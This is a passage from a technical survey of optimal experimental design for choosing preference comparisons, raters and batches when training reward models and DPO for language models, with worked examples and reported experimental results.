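where α lies between 0 and 1 and a lower value means less trust in the model. Beliefs then follow a cautious version of Bayes' rule, prior × likelihood^α. At α = ½, two labels count as one.

For preference labels, this caution would change the beliefs more than it would change which pairs are chosen. At α = ½, pair C's score in the running example falls from 0.135 bits to 0.074, B's from 0.0194 to 0.0097, and D's from 0.0018 to 0.0009. When a question gives little information, the robust score is close to α times the ordinary one, so the ranking stays the same. The method would also start with the extreme pair in the detail example.

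Abdulsamad and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated experiments on each of two problems where the real data were noisier than the model assumed. As they lowered α, the error of the best design fell only from 0.257 to 0.247 in a regression, and from 0.106 to 0.071 in an A/B test, which compares success rates in two groups. Ordinary Bayesian beliefs were badly overconfident in both problems, and lowering α reduced the overconfidence.

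The A/B test also shows that a cautious criterion can leave a group unsampled. With 100 people to allocate, ordinary information gain put 41 in group A, while the robust criterion put none there at α = 0.147 or below. At the lowest α tested, 0.011, the average error was higher than with ordinary information gain. At the other values it was lower, but an experiment with nobody in group A still provides no data on that group. Under a similar design for preferences, developers might never ask raters about tone. Developers also have to set α by hand before they see any data, and Abdulsamad and colleagues leave open how to adjust it as data arrive.

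A more specific approach is to design under an alternative model. Developers simulate raters with one model, analyse the simulated answers with the simpler model they plan to fit, and score each comparison by the outcome. Antony Overstall and James McGree proposed designs of this kind. Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, apply the idea to information gain. Their expected generalised information gain is

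E*[ log P(y | θ, fitted model) − log P(y | fitted model) ],

where E* averages over parameters and answers under the alternative model. Unlike ordinary information gain, it can be negative.

Suppose developers think a formal and a casual tone are equally likely to be better, and that raters pick the better one 98% of the time. They would then expect a label to provide 0.86 bits. If raters are right only 75% of the time, the label's generalised gain is −0.43 bits, because each wrong answer moves the developers' beliefs too far in the wrong direction. When raters are less than about 83% accurate, a label makes those beliefs worse on average.

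Catanach and Das also propose expected discriminatory information, which measures how well an experiment can reveal that the model is wrong. It is the average log ratio between the probabilities that the alternative model and the fitted model give to the answers. In the detail example, after the line has settled at b = −0.5, the extreme pair scores zero because both models predict the same 8%. The pair 1 against 0 scores 0.59 bits because the curve predicts 82% and the line 38%. Ten labels on that pair would typically favour the curve by about 60 to 1. A few labels chosen this way would have shown the developers that the line was wrong, provided they had thought of a curve as the alternative.

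The main drawback of both measures is that developers must either list plausible alternatives to their model or calculate how sensitive the result is to small changes in it. Catanach and Das demonstrate both measures on physical systems. In a model of an F-16 aircraft, the generalised gain was about four times as sensitive to errors in the dynamics under some designs as under others. Ordinary information gain varied much less between designs, so a designer could gain much more robustness by giving up a little information.

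Neither these two papers nor the one by Tang and colleagues includes a test on preference data.

### Choosing raters as well as pairs

Differences between raters are the one kind of misspecification here for which researchers have tested a remedy on recorded human preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each rater a reliability β for each category of question, so that a rater may be careful about law and careless about music. Like Xing's attention factor, β multiplies the score gap, so one label adds

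β² p(1 − p) zzᵀ

to the Fisher information. Their method picks the pair and the rater together, by the largest D gain.

The most reliable rater is provably not always the most informative. The table shows how much information each of two raters gives about the score gap.

| True score gap | Rater with β = 1 | Rater with β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.022 |

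The careful rater is far more useful on close pairs. On clear pairs this rater almost never makes a mistake, so the answers give little information about the size of the gap. Above a gap of about 1.3, the less reliable rater is more informative. Developers could therefore save their best raters for difficult comparisons.

Liu and colleagues go further and infer that developers should include non-lawyers among the raters of legal questions because their insights can be valuable. The theorem doesn't support this. Noise helps only in measuring the size of a gap, and only if β is known. A more reliable rater is always preferable for identifying the better answer.

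In one simulation, they used five features, 20 raters and 1,000 labels. They then tested the method on PRISM, a dataset in which people scored answers from several language models. They turned the scores into 42,306 comparisons and sorted the people into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. They used 5,000 labels to train a linear reward model on 3,072 frozen features from Gemma-7b-it. For the last two columns below, each reward model picked the best of two to four answers to a question, and the researchers averaged the scores people had given its picks.

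| What the method chooses | Error in the weights (simulation) | Human score, batches of 50 | Human score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs and raters | 1.25 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Raters only | 2.16 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Pairs only | 1.48 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Pairs only, without p(1 − p) | 1.84 | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Neither (random) | 3.30 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing both did best throughout, and its lead on human scores was statistically significant against every alternative. But its lead over random selection was only 0.5 to 1.0 points, and choosing pairs alone did worse than random selection at both batch sizes. The simulated errors are also large. Setting every weight to zero would give an error of 1.12 by the same measure, lower than any method achieved.

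The method needs to know the reliabilities, but β and θ enter the model only as a product, so the data can't distinguish a careful rater from a strong preference without a further assumption. Liu and colleagues set the reliability of all 14 groups to 1 in one topic, which assumes that the groups are equally reliable on that topic, although fixing one value would have been enough to set the scale. Liu and colleagues also estimated the other reliabilities from labelled comparisons before selection began, so a new project would first have to collect labels for calibration.

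In a robustness check, they added random errors of up to 3 to reliabilities between 0 and 2, and the results stayed stable. They describe using the wrong values to select pairs and raters, which tests whether a wrong model chooses bad data. It is less clear whether the check covers the harm done when the wrong values also enter the fit. All the errors were positive, so the check did not test what happens when a careful rater is mistaken for a careless one.

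### When raters want different things

Reliability can't represent a rater who wants the opposite of what others do, because β is never negative. Suppose 60% of raters mildly prefer a formal tone, with a weight of 1, and 40% strongly prefer a casual one, with a weight of −4. If the developers fit one weight to everybody, the weight they get depends on which pairs they show.

| Difference in formality | Raters who choose the formal answer | Fitted weight on formality |
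|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.6% | −0.98 |
| 1 | 44.6% | −0.22 |
| 5 | 59.6% | +0.08 |

Narrow pairs recover the average weight of −1. Wide pairs come close to a majority vote, because each rater is nearly certain of their choice and only the number of raters on each side matters. D-optimality starts with the widest pairs and entropy sampling selects the narrowest, so the two rules can lead to opposite conclusions about tone with the same raters. When the model is right, every design estimates the same weight.

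Giving each group its own reliability makes things worse. With one shared weight, the model can describe only one of the groups and must treat the other as guessing. On pairs that differ by one unit, the best fit describes the 40%, because their choices are much more consistent, and sets the reliability of the 60% to zero. A rater with zero reliability adds no Fisher information, so a D-optimal rule would stop assigning the majority comparisons about tone.

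Developers can check for this by asking each rater several similar questions. In the example, a rater's choices on two pairs that differ by one unit of formality match 75% of the time, while the choices of two randomly chosen raters match 51% of the time. If raters were guessing, both figures would be about 50%.

Once developers know that the groups differ, they can fit separate weights for each. With PRISM's 14 groups and 3,072 features, they would have to estimate 43,008 weights from 5,000 labels, so the groups would have to share most of them. Even with perfect estimates, the developers would have to decide whether a strong preference held by 40% of people should outweigh a mild one held by 60%. They can't settle this from choices alone, because a group's weight of −4 may mean that its raters care more about tone or only that they answer more consistently.

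## What design theory predicts for collecting preference data

If the reward model is roughly right and raters roughly agree, developers can use design theory to predict how much they should save by selecting comparisons carefully, and on which pairs. They can check many of the assumptions before buying any labels.

### When random selection is good enough

As the 1,000-pair pool in the discussion of D- and G-optimality showed, random selection is close to optimal when the pool covers the features evenly but does badly when an important direction is rare. The size of the loss depends on how it is measured. Suppose a reward model has ten features, and each pair in the pool differs in exactly one of them, by one unit. Nine of the features account for 11% of the pairs each, and the tenth accounts for 1%. If all comparisons are equally noisy, the D-optimal design gives each feature 10% of the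 labels, while random selection keeps the pool's proportions.

Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe (2022), in *Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Models via Graph Laplacians*, measure such losses by D-efficiency. They divide the design's determinant by the best possible one and take the root for the number of parameters, so that an efficiency of one half means twice as many labels. Here it is

(0.11⁹ × 0.01 / 0.1¹⁰)^(1/10) = (1.1⁹ × 0.1)^(1/10) ≈ 0.87.

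By this measure, random selection needs only about 16% more labels. The table gives the variance of the predicted score gap, in units of the noise variance divided by the number of labels.

| Pairs | Random selection | D-optimal design |
|---|---|---|
| Differ in a common feature | 9.1 | 10 |
| Differ in the rare feature | 100 | 10 |
| Average over random pairs from the pool | 10 | 10 |

Random selection needs ten times as many labels for the rare feature. D-efficiency is even less sensitive to such a loss when there are more features. If one of 4,096 features gets a tenth of its fair share and the others split the rest equally, D-efficiency is still 99.97%.

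The last row means that developers who test both reward models on random pairs from the same pool should see no average difference in precision. Even a V-optimal design lowers the average in that row only from 10 to 9.5. Developers can see the benefit of selection only by testing the rare pairs separately.

This matters most when the rare feature concerns safety. Suppose it records whether an answer gives harmful medical advice, and 73% of raters prefer the safer answer. Out of 500 random labels, about five concern this feature, and a majority of five raters favours the harmful answer 12% of the time. The D-optimal design collects 50 such labels, which cuts the chance of a harmful majority to well under one in a thousand but raises the variance for each common feature by 10%.

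D-optimality doesn't account for how much a feature matters, so it would give the same 10% to a rare quirk of spacing. A neural network's features may include many such quirks. Developers who know which behaviour is dangerous can reserve a share of the labels for it. To collect 500 labels on a feature found in 1% of pairs, without repeating a pair, they need a pool of 50,000 pairs.

Before ordering labels, developers can average zzᵀ over the pool to get M, then find the largest value of zᵀM⁻¹z among the pairs. Dividing that value by the number of features gives the ratio of the worst-case variance under random selection to the lowest possible worst-case variance, again assuming equal noise. In the example, this ratio is 10.

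Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, prove that choosing prompts at random can fail badly. Their example has N prompts with two answers each. The feature difference between the answers is (1, 0) for every prompt but one, where it is (−½, √3/2). The true weights are α(½, √3/2), so the first answer is better by α/2 on every prompt. If there are far fewer labels than prompts, random selection will probably miss the prompt that differs. The best fit with weights of length at most α is then (α, 0), which ranks that prompt's answers in the wrong order.

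Rater noise contributes almost nothing to this failure, because Das and colleagues set α to 2 log(N − 1), which makes each label correct with probability 1 − 1/N. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, the probability of failure is at least 98%. The loss in reward is 9.2 units on the one odd prompt, but less than 0.001 on average over all prompts. Das and colleagues judge a reward model by its worst prompt, which is reasonable if that prompt is dangerous but harsh if it is only unusual.

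The example doesn't require adaptive selection, although they use the result to argue for it. The developers know the feature differences in advance, so they could fix a D-optimal design before collecting any labels. That design would divide the labels equally between the two kinds of prompt, and one correct label for each kind is enough to recover the true weights under the same limit on their length.

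Das and colleagues also tested a practical version of their method, APO, on film reviews written by GPT-2, with a sentiment classifier supplying the preferences. A reward model trained on 5% of the pairs, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. In a second test, on Anthropic's dialogue data, they filled more than half of the training pool with pairs whose two responses got similar scores from another reward model, expecting random selection to do poorly. APO again did better than random selection. Neither result shows how many comparisons APO would save on a pool that nobody has skewed.

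According to Stanford's course, active selection should help most with diverse prompts, large pools and budgets below 10,000 labels. The ten-feature example supports the claim about diverse prompts, if diversity means that some important differences are rare. A larger pool helps only if it adds new kinds of pairs or more of the rare ones. Ten times as many pairs in the same proportions would not change the efficiency of random selection.

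### How many different pairs a design needs

The limit of d(d + 1)/2 different pairs, mentioned with the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, comes from the size of the information matrix. That matrix is a weighted average of the matrices for single pairs, and it has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries because it is symmetric. By Carathéodory's theorem, developers can reproduce the best average with at most that many pairs.

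| Features | Most pairs an optimal design needs |
|---|---|
| 10 | 55 |
| 100 | 5,050 |
| 768 (small GPT-2) | 295,296 |
| 4,096 (LLaMA 7B) | 8,390,656 |

With ten features and 5,000 labels, developers could therefore show 55 pairs to about 90 raters each and lose nothing in theory. With the feature counts Liu and colleagues list for language models, the limit on distinct pairs exceeds most labelling budgets, so the theorem gives no reason to expect repeated pairs.

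Repeating the same few pairs many times is risky when the features are learned, even if there are few features. A network with millions of weights can memorise 55 pairs without learning anything that applies to other pairs. With too few pairs, a wrong model can also go undetected, as in the example of the straight line fitted to a curved reward. This can happen because a linear reward model with d weights can exactly match any majorities on d pairs whose feature differences are linearly independent.

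Repetition also relies on raters making independent mistakes. An answer may contain a falsehood that fools nearly everyone, or a joke that the features don't capture. Suppose each pair's true gap differs from z·θ by a fixed offset, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across pairs. Near even odds, a hundred labels on one pair estimate z·θ with a variance of about 0.29, of which 0.25 comes from the offset and won't shrink with more labels. A hundred labels on a hundred different pairs with the same z give a variance of about 0.04.

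The theory is therefore more useful for deciding how many labels each direction should get than for choosing individual pairs. Within a direction, developers should usually spread the labels over different pairs. They can label some pairs more than once to measure how often raters disagree, which they can't learn from one label per pair without assuming the model is correct.

### Who is compared with whom

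If answers have no shared features, each answer's score is a separate unknown. The comparisons then form a graph, with answers as points and compared pairs as lines. A pair's feature difference z has an entry of 1 for one answer, −1 for the other, and 0 for the rest. The average of zzᵀ over the labels is the graph's Laplacian matrix. Weighting each zzᵀ by p(1 − p) before averaging gives the Fisher information per label.

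Adding a constant to every score doesn't change any comparison, so the comparison graph's Laplacian always has one eigenvalue of zero. If the graph splits into two unconnected parts, it has a second zero eigenvalue, and labels within each part can't show how scores in one compare with scores in the other. The second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, therefore measures how well connected the graph is. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that if the scores stay within a fixed range, the total squared error in d scores is at most proportional to d/(λ₂n), where n is the number of labels.

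This error is of order d²/n for the best graphs. These include the complete graph, in which every pair is compared, and the star, in which one reference answer is compared with all the others. For a chain, or for two dense groups joined by a single pair, the error is at least of order d³/n in the worst case.

The table shows this for 100 answers of nearly equal quality, with the labels spread evenly over the pairs in each graph. The last column compares how many labels each graph needs for the same average variance of the scores.

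| Graph | Different pairs | D-efficiency | Labels needed, relative to the complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4,950 | 100% | 1 |
| Each answer against four random others | 200 | about 85% | about 1.5 |
| Star | 99 | 52% | 2.0 |
| Two complete groups of 50, joined by one pair | 2,451 | 94% | 14 |
| Chain | 99 | 52% | 34 |

D-efficiency again gives poor warning of a bad design. It is higher for the two groups than for the star, although the two groups need seven times as many labels, and it is the same for the star and the chain. Kirchhoff's matrix tree theorem, which Röttger and colleagues use, explains why. Once one score is fixed, the determinant of the information matrix is a sum over all the ways of linking every answer without forming a loop. The star and the chain each have exactly one. The two dense groups have a vast number, which raises the determinant even though every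 one of them depends on the single pair joining the groups.

A chain can still be D-optimal when scores are far apart, as in Kahle and colleagues' examples. For answers of similar quality, a sparse random graph is a good practical choice. Shah and colleagues recommend sparse, well-connected graphs when labels are limited, because these graphs need far fewer comparisons than a complete graph. It is better to assign partners evenly than to draw every pair independently, because after 230 independent draws among 100 answers, about one answer on average has never appeared.

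Comparing answers indirectly by adding up the score gaps between them also relies on the Bradley–Terry model. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) shows that a connected graph is not enough when the model assumes only a consistent order, with no formula for turning score gaps into probabilities. Some direct comparisons between distant answers are therefore useful as a check.

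### Comparing answers to different prompts

Raters normally compare answers to the same prompt, so the graph has a separate part for each prompt. Features shared across prompts let a label on one prompt inform the scores on another. But if a feature has the same value for all answers to a prompt, it cancels out of every comparison, so its weight remains unknown.

This does no harm for many uses. Developers who pick the best answer to each prompt never compare scores between prompts. Reinforcement learning usually penalizes the model for drifting from its original version. A constant added to all scores for one prompt cancels out of the formula that Liu and colleagues give for the ideal policy under this penalty. The missing information matters if developers block answers based on a fixed score threshold, or look for the prompts on which the model does worst.

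Comparing answers across prompts would connect the parts. With 1,000 prompts, this would take at least 999 well-placed pairs. If each prompt has eight answers, the pool of possible pairs would also grow from 28,000 to about 32 million.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require both answers in a comparison to come from the same prompt, and argues that comparing answers to different prompts improves the labels. If scores are normally distributed around a different mean for each prompt, answers to different prompts differ more in score on average, so raters make fewer mistakes. If the prompt means vary as much as the scores of answers to a single prompt, the typical gap is about 1.4 times as wide.

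Fewer mistakes don't guarantee more useful information, because the wider spread in cross-prompt pairs comes from differences between prompts, which may be irrelevant to choosing an answer, and it reduces p(1 − p). The argument also holds only if people can compare a poem with a piece of tax advice as consistently as they compare two poems. Cross-prompt pairs should therefore help most when developers need one scale for all prompts, or when answers to the same prompt are too similar for raters to tell apart.

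### Ranking several answers at once

A rater who ranks K answers gives an opinion on K(K − 1)/2 pairs, but those opinions are not independent. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the rater picks the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on. The information is easy to calculate when all the answers have equal scores:

1. When m answers remain, the next pick contributes 1/m² to the information on each pair among them.
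2. A given pair is still among the last m answers with probability m(m − 1)/(K(K − 1)).
3. Adding up the picks gives each pair (K − H)/(K(K − 1)), where H = 1 + ½ + … + 1/K.
4. An ordinary comparison at even odds contributes ¼, so the whole ranking is worth 2(K − H) independent comparisons.

If the rater names only the best answer, the reply is worth 2(K − 1)/K comparisons, which is always less than two.

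| Answers shown | Pairs among them | Worth of a full ranking, in comparisons | Worth of naming only the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 21 | 8.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 45 | 14.1 | 1.8 |

Counting a ranking of seven answers as 21 separate comparisons would therefore overstate the evidence by a factor of 2.4. The ranking may still be efficient, because the rater reads only seven answers, while getting about the same evidence from nine separate comparisons would mean reading 18. The calculation assumes that raters take as much care over sixth place as over first. Shah and colleagues cite advice from psychology to show people no more than seven options.

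Theoretical results for raters who name only the winner agree with the last column. Shah and colleagues find that showing more answers changes the error only by a constant factor. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) finds the same for the number of rounds needed to rank n items.

Choosing which answers to rank together is a much larger search than choosing pairs, since there are about 17 trillion ways to pick ten answers from 100. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) makes the search manageable with an algorithm called DopeWolfe. The algorithm calculates zᵀV⁻¹z once for each of the 4,950 pairs, where V here is the information matrix of the current design, and scores a set of answers by adding up the values of its pairs. At each step it scores a random sample of sets, up to 100,000 in the largest experiments, and moves some of the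 labels to the highest-scoring set. Each step adds at most one new set, so the finished design uses few sets.

DopeWolfe counts all K(K − 1)/2 pairs in a set at full value. When all the answers are close in score, this overstates the information in sets of the same size by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the choice among them. It would distort a choice between sets of different sizes. DopeWolfe also ignores p(1 − p).

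Thekumparampil and colleagues tested DopeWolfe on three question-answering datasets. With simulated raters, 100 features and 100 to 1,000 rankings, the sets it chose led to fewer pairs of answers in the wrong order than random sets or sets chosen by clustering. The error also fell when each simulated rater ranked three answers instead of two. For two of the datasets, the researchers also used the recorded rankings, which they treated as free of noise, and DopeWolfe beat random selection at every set size tested.

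For a fixed number of rankings, the error bound grows with K⁴, where K is the number of answers in each ranking, so it seems to favour pairs. This growth is an artefact of the proof, since a ranking of more answers contains more information under the model. The experiments don't settle which set size is the best value for money, because they treat a ranking of three answers as costing the same as a comparison of two.

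### When it pays to wait for answers

When developers want to estimate the weights precisely, waiting for answers before choosing more pairs helps only by improving their guess of p(1 − p). A simulation by Röttger and colleagues can help gauge how much this can save. They simulated people choosing the best of three items drawn from a set of six, and compared showing all 20 possible triples equally often with using the D-optimal design for the true scores.

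| Standard deviation of the scores | Average D-efficiency of equal shares | Average number of sets in the D-optimal design |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 20.0 |
| 1 | 89% | 11.3 |
| 1.5 | 68% | 6.9 |
| 2 | 54% | 5.9 |

Adaptive methods don't know the true scores at the start, so these efficiencies limit how many labels they could save here. They can save almost none when scores are close together, but might save nearly half when scores are widely spread. For the estimated strengths of 13 Indian cricket teams, Röttger and colleagues find that playing every pair equally often is 98.8% efficient, so a different schedule could hardly improve on it. The actual schedule of matches was 77.5% efficient.

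Adaptation helps far more when developers want to put every pair in the right order, because they can learn which pairs are hard only from the raters' answers, as in Zhao and Jun's example with one hard pair among 100. Batching delays this learning, so it does more harm there than in a project that only needs accurate weights.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues propose a rule for when a robot or other agent that learns from comparisons of its behaviour should query raters. The agent collects pairs without asking about them until the determinant of the unweighted information matrix, including the new pairs, has grown by a factor of 1 + C. Greedy D-optimal selection then chooses which of the collected pairs to ask about, and raters can answer these in parallel. The selection stops early if it reaches the determinant that labelling every collected pair once would have given.

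Waiting is cheap because the uncertainty can't change much in the meantime. Until the determinant has doubled, the estimated variance of any score gap can't fall by more than half. Over T rounds, the number of batches is at most

(d / log(1 + C)) · log(1 + TG²/(λd)),

where G limits the size of the features and λ is the strength of the prior. The bound on lost reward grows only by a factor of √(1 + C). With ten features, 10,000 rounds, C = 1 and G²/λ = 1, this allows about 100 batches, at the price of a bound 41% higher. With 4,096 features it allows about 7,300 batches, so it guarantees little saving in rounds of labelling.

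The rule mainly saves waiting time. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, any method with this rate of regret needs a number of labels proportional to T. In their test on a simulated cart balancing a pole, D-optimal selection reached the highest reward with far fewer labels than the versions without it. The task was simple, and a program supplied the preferences.

The rule also suggests that batches should grow as data accumulate. If n labels spread evenly over d directions and outweigh the prior, the determinant grows as nᵈ. With one feature, it doubles each time n doubles; with ten, it doubles each time n grows by 7%. If a vendor delivers 3,200 labels in six equal weekly batches, developers have few chances to correct early mistakes. Batches of 100, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 would let them refit the model three times within the first 400 labels.

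Developers also have to prevent duplicates within a batch. The practical version of APO picks the most uncertain pairs using a matrix that it updates only after each batch. In Das and colleagues' example, all the prompts start out equally uncertain, so the first batch would probably miss the odd prompt. The second would include it, but the rest of that batch would be prompts that all have the same feature difference. Greedy selection that updates the matrix after each choice would pick the odd prompt first or second, before any rater had answered.

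## How the criteria perform when language models are trained

Design theory predicts that careful selection saves many labels when the pool contains rare but important kinds of pairs, and few when it doesn't. Reported savings in experiments on language models range from tenfold to none. The experiments differ in who wrote the answers, what the researchers trained and how they measured success, and most used a program in place of human raters.

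### The first tests, from 2022 to 2024

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, took 92,858 real human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and hid the results. At each step, a program drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the result of one, until a reward model with 417 million parameters had learned from 4,096 of them. The program picked which of the 16 to reveal by random selection, entropy sampling, ensemble variance or a form of Thompson sampling. Over five runs, none of the other three methods did significantly better than random selection.

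The researchers suggest two causes. People disagreed much more about some comparisons than others, so entropy sampling probably selected pairs between which they were nearly indifferent. That doesn't explain why ensemble variance failed, since it should be unaffected by this noise. To check the ensemble, the researchers replaced the people with a model trained on all the recorded choices, so that they knew the exact probability of each choice. The rank correlation between the ensemble members' disagreement and the ensemble's error never exceeded 0.36. All the members had started from the same pretrained network, which probably left them too similar. The result is therefore stronger evidence against ensembles of fine-tuned models than against variance as a criterion.

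Later work had better results. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), double Thompson sampling reached high performance with far fewer queries than passive collection. It relied on an epistemic neural network, a model that produces many plausible predictions for each answer, with their spread used as a measure of uncertainty. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) combined the model's uncertainty with a bonus for varied prompts and substantially reduced the number of labels needed. The bonus was crucial for avoiding redundant choices, a problem BatchBALD also addresses.

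Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, tested direct preference optimization (DPO) with GPT-4 as the rater. Their main rule picks the pairs with the widest gap between the language model's implied rewards, which is a form of maximum predicted difference. They trained models of about 800 million parameters to write positive film reviews and to summarise Reddit posts, adding 128 labels per round and averaging the results over nine runs. With 256 labels, the film-review model beat its original version 82% of the time under this rule and 76% under random selection. With 768 labels, the figures were 90% and 88%. On summaries, the rule's lead over random selection grew from one percentage point at 256 labels to four at 512.

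Muldrew and colleagues found that the model confidently predicted the wrong preference for many of the chosen pairs, which may help explain this success. Wide predicted gaps can be informative while the model is overconfident, but should become less so as it improves, because a well-calibrated forecast of a wide gap leaves little to learn from the label. The rule made no difference in the first round, because the untrained model implies a reward of zero for every answer.

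These papers are hard to compare because they use similar names for different rules. Muldrew and colleagues also tested an "entropy" rule, which picks prompts that the language model is unsure how to answer, and found little or no gain. Shen and colleagues equate this rule with entropy sampling, which picks pairs whose predicted preference is close to 50%. *CoAct* (2026) attributes to Muldrew and colleagues a "preference certainty" rule that picks the least certain pairs, but Muldrew and colleagues recommended picking the most certain ones.

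### D-optimal selection on last-layer features

Shen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of the classical criteria. Their eight rules were random selection, entropy sampling, maximum predicted difference, BatchBALD, the determinant without p(1 − p), two versions of D-optimality, and a coreset method, which searches for a small set of pairs that would give nearly the same fit as the whole pool. One version of D-optimality includes the information from earlier labels, and the other uses only the new batch.

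Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3 8B answered prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets, and existing reward models served as raters. In each round, the researchers drew 500 prompts with ten answers each and sampled 20,000 candidate pairs. They used each rule to select 125 to 1,000 of these pairs, then retrained a small network on fixed embeddings of the answers. They measured how well the resulting reward model ranked 500 answers to each test prompt, and how good the answer it ranked highest was.

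Both versions of D-optimality performed best and varied least across five runs, while the alternatives were often unstable. The researchers present these results as learning curves and don't give a single figure for the labels saved. In a smaller example with two features, D-optimality often compared many points with the same anchor, which links them with few comparisons, while entropy sampling mostly paired points with similar rewards.

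The D-optimal rules also did better with smaller batches, and the way Shen and colleagues choose a batch may explain why. They score each pair by how fast the determinant of the whole pool's information matrix M would fall if they slightly reduced that pair's weight, which is proportional to

p(1 − p) zᵀM⁻¹z.

Two identical pairs get the same score, so choosing the highest-scoring pairs can fill a large batch with near-duplicates. Frequent retraining also keeps the features and the values of p up to date. The other rules showed no clear trend with batch size.

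Allowing comparisons between answers to different prompts helped in most cases. It helped entropy sampling most, probably because such pairs are less often near-copies. But the raters here were reward models, which can compare answers to different prompts as easily as answers to the same prompt, and whose scores may not be on the same scale for every prompt. People might therefore label these pairs differently.

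Shen and colleagues suspect that last-layer designs work because the embeddings are already close to linear features. Liu and colleagues caution that nobody has fully studied how well such local approximations work for deep reward models. The test also kept the language model behind the embeddings fixed. Gleave and Irving trained the whole network and found no gain, but they didn't test D-optimality.

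### Seeking wide gaps in quality

The clearest gains for DPO come from ActiveUltraFeedback, in which Melikidze and colleagues compared rules from dueling bandits with two of their own. They had 30 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answer about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, a rule picked two of the 30 answers. An AI judge, Qwen 3 235B, scored both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the one with the higher average became the preferred answer. An ensemble of small networks on top of a fixed reward model predicted each answer's score, with an interval around it, and learned from the labels after every 64 prompts.

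DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap according to these intervals. The companion method, double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS), pairs the best answer under one random draw with the worst under another, so its choices vary more.

Suppose four answers have predicted scores of 3, 1, 1 and −1, with intervals of ±0.5, ±1.5, ±1.5 and ±0.5. The maximum uncertainty rule pairs the two middle answers, because the chance that one beats the other could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. DeltaUCB and DRTS pair the top answer with the bottom one, although the top answer's chance of winning is already at least 95%. A label on the middle pair would give the reward model more information, but pairing the top and bottom answers gives the language model a clearer contrast between good and bad.

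The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each rule's dataset in two ways. They fine-tuned it with DPO and averaged its scores on four benchmarks for mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat. Separately, they turned it into a reward model and tested that on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The starting scores were 0.506 for the four-benchmark average and 0.290 for RewardBench 2. The table gives the gains and the judge's average scores for the chosen pairs on a scale from 1 to 5.

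| Rule | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Gain in mean downstream score | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 | 3.6 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Maximum uncertainty | 3.7 | 3.2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.9 | 4.6 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.9 | 4.7 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | 4.8 | 2.0 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.7 | 2.1 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
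| Best against worst, after judging all 30 | 4.9 | 1.6 | +0.111 | +0.318 |

Maximum uncertainty was among the worst rules for DPO. For the reward model, it was slightly better than random selection, but by less than the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. It mostly picked answers from small, older models, whose quality is erratic. A reward model benefits from data on how good such answers are, but a language model learns little from a choice between two mediocre ones.

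When the researchers repeated the selection with five random seeds, DeltaUCB averaged +0.101 downstream and +0.282 on RewardBench 2, and DRTS averaged +0.114 and +0.277. Both rules therefore keep their large lead over random selection in DPO but lose almost all of their lead in reward modelling. DeltaUCB's original +0.339 is about five standard deviations above its five-seed average. Tuning may explain part of the difference, because the researchers tuned the uncertainty model separately for each selection rule and each of the two uses, while random selection has none to tune.

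In the table, about 70% of DeltaUCB's downstream lead over random selection comes from the chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers. DeltaUCB also did better on truthfulness and mathematics, but its gain on instruction following was smaller than random selection's (+0.025 compared with +0.028).

The saving in labels was also much larger for DPO. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DeltaUCB or DRTS, the fine-tuned model beat one trained on 60,000 random pairs, saving at least 83%. Reward models needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match the full dataset collected without active selection, saving only about a third. The 80% saving suggested in Stanford's course is therefore realistic for DPO in this setting, but not for reward modelling. These savings are only in labels, and generating 30 answers to every prompt takes a lot of computing.

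The advantage also depends on the training method. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, the two new rules remained among the best and needed far fewer pairs than the others. Random pairs did much better than they had with DPO, but only when the dataset was large.

### Choosing pairs while the model learns

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a rule like the one Muldrew and colleagues proposed on newer models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The rule first picks the prompts for which the model's uncertainty about its answers is highest, then the pairs of answers with the widest gap in implied reward. The model being trained generated the answers, and the researchers kept updating it with DPO as the labels came in.

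The table shows how often the trained model beat its starting version on prompts about harmlessness, according to four judges. Each figure is the average of three runs, with random selection listed first and the active rule second.

| Judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 86.3% / 87.5% | 60.2% / 60.5% | 54.9% / 75.9% |
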